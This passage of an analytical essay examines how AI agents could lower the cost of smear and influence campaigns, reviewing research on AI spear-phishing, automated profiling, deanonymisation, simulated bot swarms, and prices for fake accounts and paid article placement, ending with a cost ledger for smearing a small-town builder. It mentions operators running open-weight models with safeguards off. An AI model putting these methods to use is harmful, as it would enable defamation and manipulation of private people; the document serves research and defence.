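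The Internet Research Agency is an awkward example for the labour view. It already had plenty of paid staff, and if it still had no detectable effect on Twitter, more posts or better-timed ones might not have had one either. Schroeder and colleagues partly concede this. They do not blame the result entirely on technical shortcomings, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. They call their pathways to harm "conditional claims" and expect growing public scepticism, among other things, to limit the damage.

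Labour is also cheap in some places. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the warning to Africa. But the Kenyan influencers who spoke to Mozilla's researchers worked for a few dollars and posted from real accounts with real friends. An operator who can hire people on those terms saves little by replacing them with software, and loses access to their friends.

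Much of what makes a swarm frightening in politics is useless against a builder in a small town. A thousand strangers with opinions about her would look absurd, and testing many versions of a message requires a steady stream of reactions, which the officials who score the bids don't provide. Persistence might matter, though. An agent posing as a former employee can email the council, answer its sceptical questions consistently and keep this up for a month. A freelancer would charge for those hours or, more likely, not bother. If the labour view is right about private targets, each cheap attack will probably get the kind of attention that only expensive ones used to get.

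### The attention view

The attention view is older than agents. In October 2023, *Misinformation Reloaded?*, by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. It addressed three of them. To the fear that there would be more misinformation, it replied that there was already far more than anyone could read. Most people saw little of it because they weren't looking for it, and the small minority who consumed most of it were already well supplied. The second fear was that misinformation would be better made, but the paper argued that producers could already make convincing fakes and often didn't bother because their audience didn't demand them. The third was that misinformation would be tailored to each reader. The paper replied that a tailored message still has to reach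 that reader, and that generative AI did nothing to improve delivery.

Renée DiResta, who used to study influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, updates the argument in a Lawfare essay, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. DiResta (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to mass-produce articles. DiResta accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion. This position is milder than the one from 2023 because it no longer depends on AI making little difference to the material itself.

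The numbers behind that doubt are in a newsletter from a month earlier, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026). It revisits six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterms. Together they had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, got no likes. DiResta concludes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

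Those networks predate ChatGPT, so they can't show what AI changes. A network that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 is better evidence. It belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, which used OpenAI's models to help build fake American personas who complained about data centres. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the network's own activity. In late August X announced that it had removed about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which posted on AI and energy, and DiResta thinks the two companies had found partly the same network. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the activity on X and found essentially no audience for it, although the operators could produce text cheaply.

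People who hold this view think operators lack attention, outlets that readers trust and accounts that last. The French campaign's operators had trouble with all three, since their fake followers soon vanished and they had to pay to get onto established news sites. An agent can write an article in a minute, but the operators still need the website's owner to publish it.

So the two views differ on the labour share, the part of a campaign's cost that pays for human work. If labour is 80% of the cost and agents take over 90% of that labour, the campaign becomes 72% cheaper, ignoring the cost of the agents. If labour is 20% of the cost, the saving is 18%. Micah Musser's cost model, also from 2023, gives figures for part of this question.

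Evidence since 2023 contradicts Simon, Altay and Mercier on production, at least in part. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, found that AI had made the production of influence campaigns faster and larger, in contrast to the more sophisticated and deceptive operations that researchers had expected. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. The site published more, and in a survey experiment readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes a different use of AI, in Russian and Chinese accounts that behave more like people.

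A recent episode also somewhat weakens the claim that credibility has to be bought. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's falsehoods, without anyone having to bribe a presenter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the American government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, treats the episode as evidence that chatbots can give a planted story more credibility than any social media post could.

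Other operators seem to be trying to produce the same effect deliberately. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 reports, none with a byline, in little more than a week. The reports were apparently aimed at search engines and AI assistants, though that doesn't establish whether the assistants used them.

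News organisations can also give a campaign credibility by mistake. During Israel's strike on Evin Prison in Tehran in June 2025, a network of some 50 accounts on X posted an AI-generated video of the attack, and several news outlets shared it as genuine, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* (2025). The video went up while the bombing was apparently still going on, so the researchers concluded that the operators had known about the strike in advance. The coverage may have been free, but it depended on that advance knowledge, which an ordinary operator could not get from an AI model. Most of the network's other posts got little attention.

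Linvill and Patrick Warren, also of Clemson, have questioned whether persuasion is the right test. In an interview published as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), they explained how they measured a Russian campaign of invented stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's wealth. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used about him before, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". The researchers counted how many posts on X about Zelenskyy contained that word before and after the story appeared. Across 11 stories, the invented material made up an average of about 8% of the conversation about him in the following week. The count presumably includes posts mocking or denying the story, but Linvill's point is that Russia cared more about changing what people discussed than what they believed.

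This result is evidence that a campaign can succeed without changing beliefs. It also supports the claim that distribution is what operators need. The stories spread because influencers shared them with communities that were ready to believe them, not because the text was cheap to produce.

Not everyone who fights disinformation accepts that demand is the limit. *Disinformation in practice* (Altay, 2026) covers a survey of 106 French practitioners in the armed forces, government, regulators, civil society and the media, who mostly blamed platforms and amplification structures instead of public appetite. They may be right, but their jobs give them more reason to think about supply than demand, and a survey of opinions can't settle the question.

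The attention view is much weaker when the target is a private person. A campaign aimed at voters fails if its posts get no likes, but likes don't matter if one council officer reads the email. It took a chain of influencers to reach 8% of the discussion of Zelenskyy, whereas a single post makes up all the online discussion of the builder in a week when nobody else mentions her. Demand also differs. Most people don't look for lies about a president, but a bank's compliance officer looks for bad news about customers as part of the job. A credible outlet may still matter, because an official who reads one strange article can ring the builder and ask about it, and will probably do so sooner if it comes from an unknown blog.

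### The market view

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* also predicted that outsourced firms would become more important, because propagandists for hire who automated their writing might gain an advantage over those who didn't. Agents strengthen this reasoning, since they can take over chores as well as writing. If three people with agents can do roughly the work of the hundred or so that Team Jorge claimed to employ, many more small groups can enter the business.

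The new cases do involve private firms. The fake think tank came from a marketing firm, and the data-centre personas from a technology contractor. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. These cases show that sellers use AI, but not that AI has increased the number of sellers. Finding that out would require repeating the Oxford researchers' count of firms.

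In 2024, David Agranovich, who works on disrupting such networks at Meta, told CyberScoop that commercial operators' services "essentially democratize access to sophisticated influence or surveillance capabilities" while hiding the client. He was talking about firms, but an agent can add another layer between the client and the post. Esteban Ponce de León of the Digital Forensic Research Lab says that when a person sets up an agent and it posts something, readers take the post for the machine's own idea. This breaks what he calls the "attribution chain" and gives the person a "deniability shield", as quoted in RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026).

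He was writing about Moltbook, a social media site where only bots post and everybody knows it. The personas in a smear campaign have to pass for people, so the excuse would be used only after somebody had exposed the campaign. Contractors who get caught already claim that the client knew nothing. Now they can add that they told the software to promote a competitor and it went further than they meant.

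The further claim that agents leave fewer insiders who can leak is an inference from the cases in the public record, and neither Agranovich nor Ponce de León makes it. Former staff of the Internet Research Agency talked to outsiders, and the files of Eliminalia and Alp Services got out, whether through a person or some other means. Suppose each person who knows about an operation has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks that year is 63% with a hundred insiders and 3% with three.

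But files can leak too, and an agent that works through many steps may leave a detailed record of them. OpenAI could describe the Chinese contractor's tactics because the contractor had been using OpenAI's product. The campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported avoided that exposure by running on Chinese open-weight models, usually with the safeguards off. So agents probably make the trade more secretive, but mainly for operators who can run their own models and keep their records safe.

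The last step is that clients may stop needing a firm. BlackCore's course in Angola pointed that way, and an agent could in principle replace the course. This is also an inference, and it conflicts with the forecast from 2023, since outsourced firms can't become more important if their clients leave them. The outcome should depend on how much clients value the contacts and cover that a firm sells besides labour. A rival bidder who runs a smear from the office laptop saves the consultant's fee but is left holding the evidence. Governments with their own security services may well decide they can manage alone. A small business would probably still rather pay someone, and would find more people willing to take the job.

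The loss of insiders hardly matters to a private target, who would seldom learn the truth anyway. It matters more to politicians and others whose enemies attract investigative reporters. A market with many small sellers could even be easier to infiltrate, because sellers without a reputation have to take on strangers, as Recorded Future's forum seller did. But each undercover purchase would expose only one freelancer and perhaps a handful of jobs, far fewer than the Team Jorge investigation did.

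### Where the views part

Someone could believe that agents cut labour costs steeply, that most campaigns will still fail for lack of an audience, and that small sellers will multiply anyway. The views differ on a few facts, but mostly on how much weight each one deserves.

How much labour agents save depends largely on how much of the job they can finish. If they get through nine steps in ten but a person has to step in at the tenth every time, the operator still needs that person on hand, and the saving is smaller than it looks. The campaigns in the Times involved agents at every stage but were crude, and the labour view holds only if that involvement matters more than the crudeness.

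The attention view may be wrong about what operators still have to buy. If AI assistants will reliably pass on a planted story, one of the scarce goods has become nearly free. The assistants repeated the falsehoods about Talarico even though he was a Senate candidate in the last weeks of a campaign and they had plenty of accurate coverage to draw on. They would have much less information about a private person, which could make them either more likely to repeat a falsehood or more likely to decline to answer.

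The most important question here may be whether a smear needs a large audience to do harm. The best numbers for the attention view are counts of likes and views, which are strong evidence about campaigns that need to reach voters but weak evidence about a campaign that needs only four readers. The labour view could therefore be roughly right about campaigns against builders, while the attention view is roughly right about campaigns against presidents.

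It is hard to establish what paid operators are doing now. Most known campaigns that used AI were run for states or political clients. If private sellers have begun taking cheap orders to smear private people, the public record would probably not show it yet.

The final question is whether defence can keep pace. Schroeder and colleagues expect a permanent arms race, in which defenders can't prevent every attack and should aim to make attacks more complicated and expensive. DiResta worries that the defenders have stopped doing the work. The Stanford observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations between 2019 and 2024, and has since closed under political pressure. Platforms used to give researchers the data from takedowns and share information with one another. This year, nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report on the data-centre personas and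 X's announcement, and X has not explained what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

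## Which parts of the work agents can do

Researchers can't ethically have an agent smear a real person, so the evidence comes from related tasks. Security researchers have had agents look people up and write them deceptive emails, and computer scientists have run whole influence campaigns inside simulated social networks. These experiments cover research, writing and fake accounts fairly well but barely test placement, where the operator needs something from an outsider, such as an editor.

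### Researching the target

Spear phishing is email fraud tailored to one person. The attacker researches the recipient, much as a smear operator researches a target, then writes a message meant to get them to click a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could do the whole job. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. One group received ordinary spam, and another received an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually read two to five sources, and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to compose an email. One of these groups received the emails unedited, while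 a researcher could correct the other group's emails before they were sent.

The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In 8% the agent found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described the wrong person. Profiling one person by hand took about 23 minutes. The unedited AI emails got as many clicks as the experts' email, but the groups of about 25 people were too small to distinguish close results, and the experts had written a single message for their whole group. Participants were also easy to find because they had given their university and field when they signed up. A smear client would normally provide that much too, as the rival bidder knows the builder's name, town and trade.

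The AI did less well in the main follow-up, which was much larger. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, built their experiment into the security training of a German university with 7,741 employees. Their system started from only an email address and used small open-weight models on the researchers' own hardware. It found public information on 4,010 of the employees. For comparison, a senior security researcher with the same information available wrote 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

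| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | About 4% |
| Written by a person | 54% (one message for the group) | 24.2% (one per recipient) |
| Written by AI for each recipient | 54% | 10.0% |
| Written by AI, corrected by a person | 56% | Not tested |

The university's staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every figure in the last column but doesn't explain why the handwritten emails did more than twice as well as the AI ones. One explanation is that the local models were weak, since ChatGPT wrote better profiles than they did in a small side trial.

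The AI also did worst with the employees who had the longest profiles, who clicked 6.3% of the time, against more than 12% for the rest. Given a lot of text, the models paraphrased, drifted off the subject and lost the concrete details that make an email convincing. These employees may simply be warier, though they were only slightly less likely than others to click on generic emails. If the models were at fault, that is a problem for smear operators, who often need to find one damaging detail among hundreds of harmless ones.

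Stronger models find far more. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and main affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists. The version that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. Human experts found 15, all correct, in about the same time. The researchers chose computer scientists because so much about them is public, so an operator would probably find less about a builder.

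At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains six or seven false ones, and nothing marks them as false. If errors fall at random, an operator's article that uses five facts from the profile has about a 70% chance of getting all five right. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which found slightly more facts but got only 79% right, the chance is 31%. A person could remove most of that risk by checking only the five facts the article uses.

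Agents can also link a target to posts the target thought were anonymous, such as an angry one written years ago under a nickname, which a smear operator would hope to find. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested this on accounts whose owners were already known. A model removed anything that directly identified the owner, and an agent with web search then tried to identify the owner from a summary of the rest. Agents identified owners without help, a task that can take a human investigator hours.

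Software can introduce errors when it condenses a person's record. *mimeo* (2026), which describes a toolkit for turning experts' public writings into profiles for AI agents, reports that the system credited a quotation to the wrong source. Such a profile can also preserve a view the person has since dropped, turn a conditional remark into a rule, or treat several copies of one source as independent confirmation. Some of these errors might help a smear operator, since a remark without its conditions is useful in an attack. A misattributed quotation is much less useful, because the target can show who really said it.

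### Writing the allegation

Writing plausible text has been the easy part for some time. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of people rated emails that a model had written from public social media data, and another group rated real phishing emails. The AI-written emails seemed less suspicious.

CounterCloud, a 2023 demonstration, went further and automated the steps around the writing. A cybersecurity professional using the name Nea Paw built it to push back against Russian messaging. Given the web address of an opposing article, it generated a counter-article and tweets, and invented journalists to go with the articles. The project cost about $400, according to the Dhaka Tribune. Hackfest's *Hacking Reality* (2023), the announcement of a conference talk on the project, described a two-month experiment in "totally autonomous" disinformation.

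CounterCloud is good evidence that one person could automate production even with the models of 2023. But Paw gave the tweets and articles to the magazine Wired instead of posting them publicly, so we don't know whether readers would have believed them or platforms would have removed them. CounterCloud's task was also easier than a smear operator's. It answered opposing articles, which supplied a subject and claims to dispute, while nobody has written anything about the builder that needs an answer.

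### Getting it published

None of these experiments involved persuading an editor, a Wikipedia volunteer or a blog's owner to carry an accusation. The closest comparison is the phishing email, an unsolicited message from an invented person that gets a stranger to act. One success in ten would be a good rate for pitches to bloggers. But clicking a link takes a second and commits the recipient to nothing, whereas a reporter who publishes an accusation may have to defend it in court. Reporters ask for documents, want to talk to the source and call the target for comment. An agent can answer emails for as long as anyone keeps writing, but it has no real former employee for the reporter to interview.

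An agent could place some material without persuading anyone. It could set up a blog, or order an article from a paid placement service if someone gave it a funded account. Paid placement can reach respectable sites, as it did when it got the French campaign's voting guide onto the Associated Press's site.

### Running the personas

Researchers have simulated the fake-account stage most directly. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Luca Luceri's team, put 50 agents on a small imitation of X. Forty played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts, and half of these leaned towards the campaign's side. The other ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one condition, the ten knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they met every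 five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent condensed into a shared plan.

Most of the difference came from the agents knowing who their teammates were. Once they knew, the share of the ten agents' reposts that went to one another rose from 82% to 96%, and meetings did not raise it further (94%). Meetings did seem to help a little with outsiders. Ordinary users reposted each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the agents didn't know their teammates, 1.02 times when they did, and 1.19 times when they also held meetings. Sympathetic users adopted the hashtag quickly and opponents more slowly.

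So an operator may not need a person to coordinate the accounts, at least on this scale. But the campaign made up a fifth of the network, and each condition ran only three times on a single model. The agents also ended up sounding alike. Their posts scored about 0.9 against one another on a similarity measure where 1 is a complete match, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users. The warning in *Science* about swarms rests on the assumption that each account will have its own voice. In this simulation, the agents converged on their own, so an operator would have to build in the variety.

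Schroeder and Cha, two of the researchers behind that warning, have since helped build a far larger simulation, described in *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026). It took campaigns through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, with 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 simulated citizens. A managing agent read the results and sent the others instructions, but never posted. The researchers simulated the same populations 13 times with each campaign and 13 times without the campaign. They also completed one run with 100,000 citizens and 10,000 campaign agents.

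Each citizen had a score from 0 to 10 for opinions such as trust in public institutions. When a citizen saw a relevant post, a language model rated it, and a fixed rule moved the score:

change in score = persuasiveness of the post × trust in its source × a weight for that citizen × a discount for repetition × a set rate × direction × the rating model's confidence

Each campaign's effect is the change with the campaign minus the change without it. Campaigns to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects each shifted the average by about 0.13 points. A campaign to lower trust in public institutions shifted it by 0.34, and its topic came to make up about 43% of the citizens' own posts, compared with 4% for the other two topics combined. This is weak evidence that attacking something is easier than promoting it, because the campaigns also differed in subject and number of aims.

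Olejnik and colleagues chose the rule, so the size of these shifts reflects their assumptions as well as the agents' work, and they don't present the shifts as estimates of real persuasion. The simulation does show that software can take a campaign through its phases in order and adjust as results come in. But the simulated campaign was easier than a real one. "Laundering", the phase closest to placement, consisted of agents relaying one another's posts, with no editor to convince. Reconnaissance meant summarising a simulated population rather than digging up one person's past.

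Extra accounts may not add much either. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that many simulated sources had no reliable advantage over a single source at the same level of exposure. The test audience consisted of language models, and people may well give more weight to forty neighbours than to one neighbour who complains forty times. Still, two or three consistent personas would be enough for a campaign aimed at a few officials.

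### What AI output looked like in real campaigns

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine operations that had used AI, most of them pro-Russian or pro-Chinese, and found that operators had given it the work of writing and creating personas, often without checking the output. Real readers notice the resulting mistakes, though simulated citizens don't. CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, published articles with the operator's AI instructions still in the text. Falsos Amigos, a network very likely based in China, disguised reports from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as independent news but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. Another pro-Chinese operation, Spamouflage, used synthetic presenters whose lips didn't match their words.

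Most of this material drew little response from real people. Shadow Play, a pro-Chinese network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had made more than 4,500 video essays by 2023 and received 120 million views. But some of the videos had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. CopyCop is harder to judge, because its posts got minimal engagement but Viginum considered the operation's visibility very high.

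Sneer Review, a network that OpenAI traced to China, looks most like a smear-for-hire operation. Accounts using its methods took both sides on China and also promoted Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party. They repeated their campaigns weekly, sometimes with the same comments. Graphika suspects that a commercial operator was working for several clients, who presumably paid for volume.

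A person could have caught most of these mistakes in seconds, so they are better evidence of how operators worked than of the models' limits. The sample, like the record of exposed firms, over-represents careless operators, and models have improved since the review came out in November 2025.

### What is left for a person

Someone has to decide what to accuse the target of. The experiments don't test this step because the researchers set the goal, a click or a hashtag, in advance. An agent can list a dozen possible allegations in a minute, and a current model could probably rank them sensibly. But an allegation works best when readers already half believe it, and in a small town, what they believe depends on things nobody has put online. The client may know, for example, that the last contractor left the council with a leaking roof and unpaid subcontractors, and that officials still resent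 it.

Dealing with journalists is also hard to automate, because a good reporter follows up a pitch with questions designed to find out whether the source exists. A human operator can sense when the reporter has lost interest in the story and begun investigating the operator. An agent that keeps answering politely at that point may be giving the reporter evidence.

A current model could probably flag the sentences in a smear article most likely to bring a defamation claim, but it can't decide how much legal risk is acceptable, because that depends on who would bear the consequences. A rival bidder who lives near the target has much more reason to worry than an operator abroad using a false name. The forum seller in Recorded Future's test purchase kept its drafts just short of alleging a crime, but an agent told to sharpen an article until it gets a reaction might turn "left a supplier unpaid"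 into "stole" without anyone deciding to make that accusation.

People checked the output in all three main research experiments, before or after it was sent. Heiding and colleagues changed the research for 8% of the emails in their corrected group and the text of 48%, though three-quarters of the text changes were trivial. Checking an email that needed no change still took about a minute. Czybik and colleagues read every message and removed four as inappropriate, probably because the models had made something up.

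At a minute per message, checking a dozen articles and emails about one target takes 12 minutes. Checking a dozen for each of a thousand targets takes 200 hours. An operator selling smears in bulk must either pay for those hours or accept errors like the ones in Graphika's cases. The need for checking therefore limits how many people an operator can target more than it protects any single victim.

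### When the target is little known

Agents help most when there is a lot to read about the target. Czybik and colleagues found no public information linked to the email addresses of nearly half of the university's employees, and university staff are probably more visible online than most people. The 30 scientists in Chen and colleagues had far more public material. *mimeo*'s strongest collections also came from prolific, English-speaking experts with a large web presence. A builder in a small town may have only a company registration, some customer reviews and a photograph on a football club's page, which a person could read in a few minutes.

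A thin public record is enough for a phishing email. The employees with the shortest profiles clicked as often as those in the middle group, because the message needed only a plausible connection to their work. A smear needs something discreditable, which an ordinary person's public record usually doesn't contain. A thin record also makes it harder to tell apart people with the same name. An agent researching the builder may mix in the record of a bankrupt builder with the same name two counties away, and the target can disprove the resulting claim with one document.

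An operator who finds nothing to distort has to invent something, and a specific invention is easy to disprove. If the article claims that a court convicted the builder of fraud in 2019, the council can look for the case. Finding none gives it reason to distrust the rest of the article and to wonder who wrote it. If the article instead starts from the builder's real dispute with a supplier and claims that she makes a habit of not paying, an official who checks will find the dispute. The builder then has to admit to the dispute and explain, at greater length than the accusation, that the goods were faulty and the two sides settled.

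Vague inventions are the exception. Nobody can look up whether the builder bullies her staff, and no document proves that something never happened in private. That is why the rape accusation against Sébastien Delogu was such a nasty choice. A claim like that needs no research, so an agent can write it about anyone, but readers have no reason to believe it unless a source they trust repeats it.

The client can often supply information that isn't online. A rival who has worked in the same town for twenty years has probably heard about the supplier, and perhaps about the divorce and the drinking. Without that gossip, an operator using an agent would have to start from the football photograph.

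## What a campaign costs before and after agents

How much an operator saves by using agents depends on how much of the budget went on labour to begin with. The cost of a campaign has five parts:

cost = hours × wage + accounts × price × replacement rate + placements × fee + model use + chance of being caught × loss if caught

The replacement rate is the number of accounts an operator has to buy for each one still working at the end of the job. The fee is what a site's owner or a go-between charges for publishing the allegation. Most jobs end without anyone getting caught, so the cost of getting caught is zero in most months, but over many jobs it averages out to a regular cost like the others.

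Ignoring the cost of running the models, the fraction of a campaign's cost that agents save is s × r, where s is labour's share of the original cost and r is the fraction of that labour the agents remove. If r is 90%, a campaign that was 70% labour becomes 63% cheaper, and one that was 30% labour becomes 27% cheaper. Agents that did all the labour and cost nothing to run would save the second campaign only another three percentage points. Few operators' accounts are public, so s has to be estimated by adding up prices.

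### Accounts and engagement

Most platforms require new users to enter a code sent by text message. A grey market sells one-time use of phone numbers to receive these codes, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of that market's prices in December 2025. Over the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Codes for X and Instagram averaged about $0.10 worldwide, and codes for WhatsApp $1.02. The Jerusalem Post reported that an American number for WhatsApp cost about $3 and quoted Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calling the costs "absolutely trivial".

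The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that these prices are for codes, not finished accounts. When the researchers used codes to try to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At the average American price, a buyer who also had to pay for the failures would spend about $1.24 per account with the worse seller.

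Finished accounts can be cheaper still, presumably because sellers make them in bulk. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, averaged prices across three markets. The researchers also bought fake likes, comments and followers for their own harmless posts and identified the 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, platforms had removed about half of those accounts, compared with 13% in the 2024 round. Dividing each price by the share of accounts that survived gives a rough cost per surviving account.

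| Platform | Average price of a fake account | Removed within five weeks | Cost per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.01 | 22% | €0.01 |
| X | €0.01 | 82% | €0.07 |
| TikTok | €0.07 | 4% | €0.08 |
| Facebook | €0.09 | 39% | €0.14 |
| YouTube | €0.07 | 55% | €0.15 |
| Bluesky | €0.12 | 55% | €0.26 |
| VKontakte (Russian) | €0.72 | 96% | about €18 |

The accounts that deliver likes in bulk are crude, so these survival rates may not hold for a persona that posts carefully in a town's Facebook group. Such a persona also takes hours to build, which adds a labour cost. A few dozen accounts still cost less than a lunch, except on VKontakte.

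Engagement is also cheap. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the study priced a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers at €1.41 on Bluesky, €2.73 on Facebook and €12.08 on X. But the money doesn't buy real readers. CTech's *Meta shuts down Israeli network pushing AI-generated propaganda in U.S. and Canada* describes a network that Meta traced in 2024 to STOIC, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv. Its operators added accounts, apparently from account farms, whenever Meta's systems removed some, and bought likes and followers from Vietnam. The network had 510 Facebook accounts and fewer than 500 Facebook followers.

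Accounts may become more expensive if agents bring many more buyers into this market. The University of Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before national elections, the price of a Telegram code rose by an average of 12% and a WhatsApp code by 15%. But a 15% rise on a price of a dollar wouldn't deter many clients.

### Paid articles

Placing a smear article costs far more than writing it. In 2019, Recorded Future hired a seller to smear a company it had invented. The seller charged $15 to write an article of up to 1,000 characters. Placing an article cost $100 to $650 on an obscure website, $1,340 on a mid-ranking site, and about $4,000 to $18,000 at the best-known outlets on the seller's list. The whole smear cost $4,200, enough to buy 280 short articles at list price. The analysts got only a few, so writing was a small part of the bill.

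The sellers may not have been able to place articles in the most expensive publications on their list. Roberts (2019), in *Disinformation for Hire*, an account of the same experiment for Fortune, reports that they refused to prove they could, citing client confidentiality. They did place four articles, including one in a newspaper nearly a century old. Another ran as sponsored content, so the seller may have bought the space from the publication's advertising staff.

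Prices elsewhere are similar. A former project manager at a communications agency said some outlets would publish what he wanted for a few hundred euros (Peruchon, 2023, *Changing the course of elections is the primary mission of influence agencies*). In India, undercover reporters for Tehelka's *The Paid News Files* recorded a man asking for 60,000 to 65,000 rupees in cash, roughly $700, for a story that would look like ordinary news.

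Writers earn much less. SEJ's *As Local News Dies, a Pay-for-Play Network Rises in Its Place* describes a freelance reporter who accepted $22 to write an article calling Sara Gideon, a candidate for the US Senate, a hypocrite. The article was for a network of 1,300 local news sites that published coverage ordered by Republican groups and corporate PR firms. Using an agent to write it would have saved the network at most $22.

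### Model use and checking

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than the average word. Suppose an agent working on one target for a month reads 10 million tokens of web pages, emails and its own notes, and writes a million. That would cost $120 at the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which are $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. It would cost $1.50 with GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI lists at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI takes up to 40% off for requests that can wait a few hours. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines pay for hardware and electricity instead.

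Finding and correcting an agent's mistakes may cost more than running the model. *Artificial Effort* (2026) measured how well models do paid online tasks. The best two got 82.5% right at an average cost of under $0.25 per task, and a cheaper one got 78% right for $0.03. Paying someone $5 an hour to spend three minutes checking each answer adds $0.25 per task, which is about as much as the best models cost and eight times as much as the cheaper one. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the economics of using language models in security work, similarly concludes that accuracy and the cost of correcting errors matter more than the price of the model, and that full automation is often not the cheapest option. Operators who don't care about errors can skip the checking, and many evidently do.

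### The contractor's campaign as a ledger

The table uses these prices to estimate the cost of the campaign against the builder, in which a freelancer spends a month on research, one article, forty fake accounts, an email to the council and a folder of screenshots. The figures are illustrative. The wages, hours and risks are guesses, and the other inputs are near the bottom and top of the prices above.

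The low column is for a campaign with a freelancer in a poor country, a cheap blog and accounts that mostly avoid removal. The high column is for one with a skilled writer who sounds local, a mid-ranking site, American WhatsApp numbers at $3 each and an account removal rate like X's. In both, agents remove 90% of the labour.

| | Low inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hours × wage | 40 × $5 = $200 | 60 × $30 = $1,800 |
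| Accounts × price × replacement rate | 40 × $0.10 × 2 = $8 | 40 × $3 × 5.5 = $660 |
| One placement | $100 | $1,340 |
| Chance of being caught × loss | 1% × $2,000 = $20 | 5% × $20,000 = $1,000 |
| **Total without agents** | **$328** | **$4,800** |
| Labour left after agents | $20 | $180 |
| Model use | $2 | $120 |
| **Total with agents** | **$150** | **$3,300** |
| Fall in cost | 54% | 31% |

Once agents do the work, placement becomes the largest item in both totals, making up two-thirds of the low one and about 40% of the high one. The risk of getting caught is the second-largest item in the high total. Labour, previously the largest item in both, drops to 13% of the low total and 5% of the high one.

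Having an agent set up a blog instead would cut most of the remaining $100 from the low total, but the council would be less likely to trust a month-old site.

The saving varies much more when cheap and expensive inputs are combined. With the $30-an-hour writer and the low column's blog, accounts and risk, the campaign costs $1,928 by hand and $310 with agents, a fall of 84%. With the $5 freelancer and the high column's other costs, it costs $3,200 by hand and $3,140 with agents, a fall of about 2%. So agents help most when the operator's time is expensive and everything else is cheap. A rival bidder who does the job alone is roughly in this position, while a troll farm, where wages are low, is in the opposite one.

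A 90% cut in labour may be too high an estimate, since somebody still has to check the work and deal with anyone who writes back. If agents remove two-thirds of the labour, a campaign costs about 40% less with low inputs and 23% less with high ones.

### The smallest job worth taking

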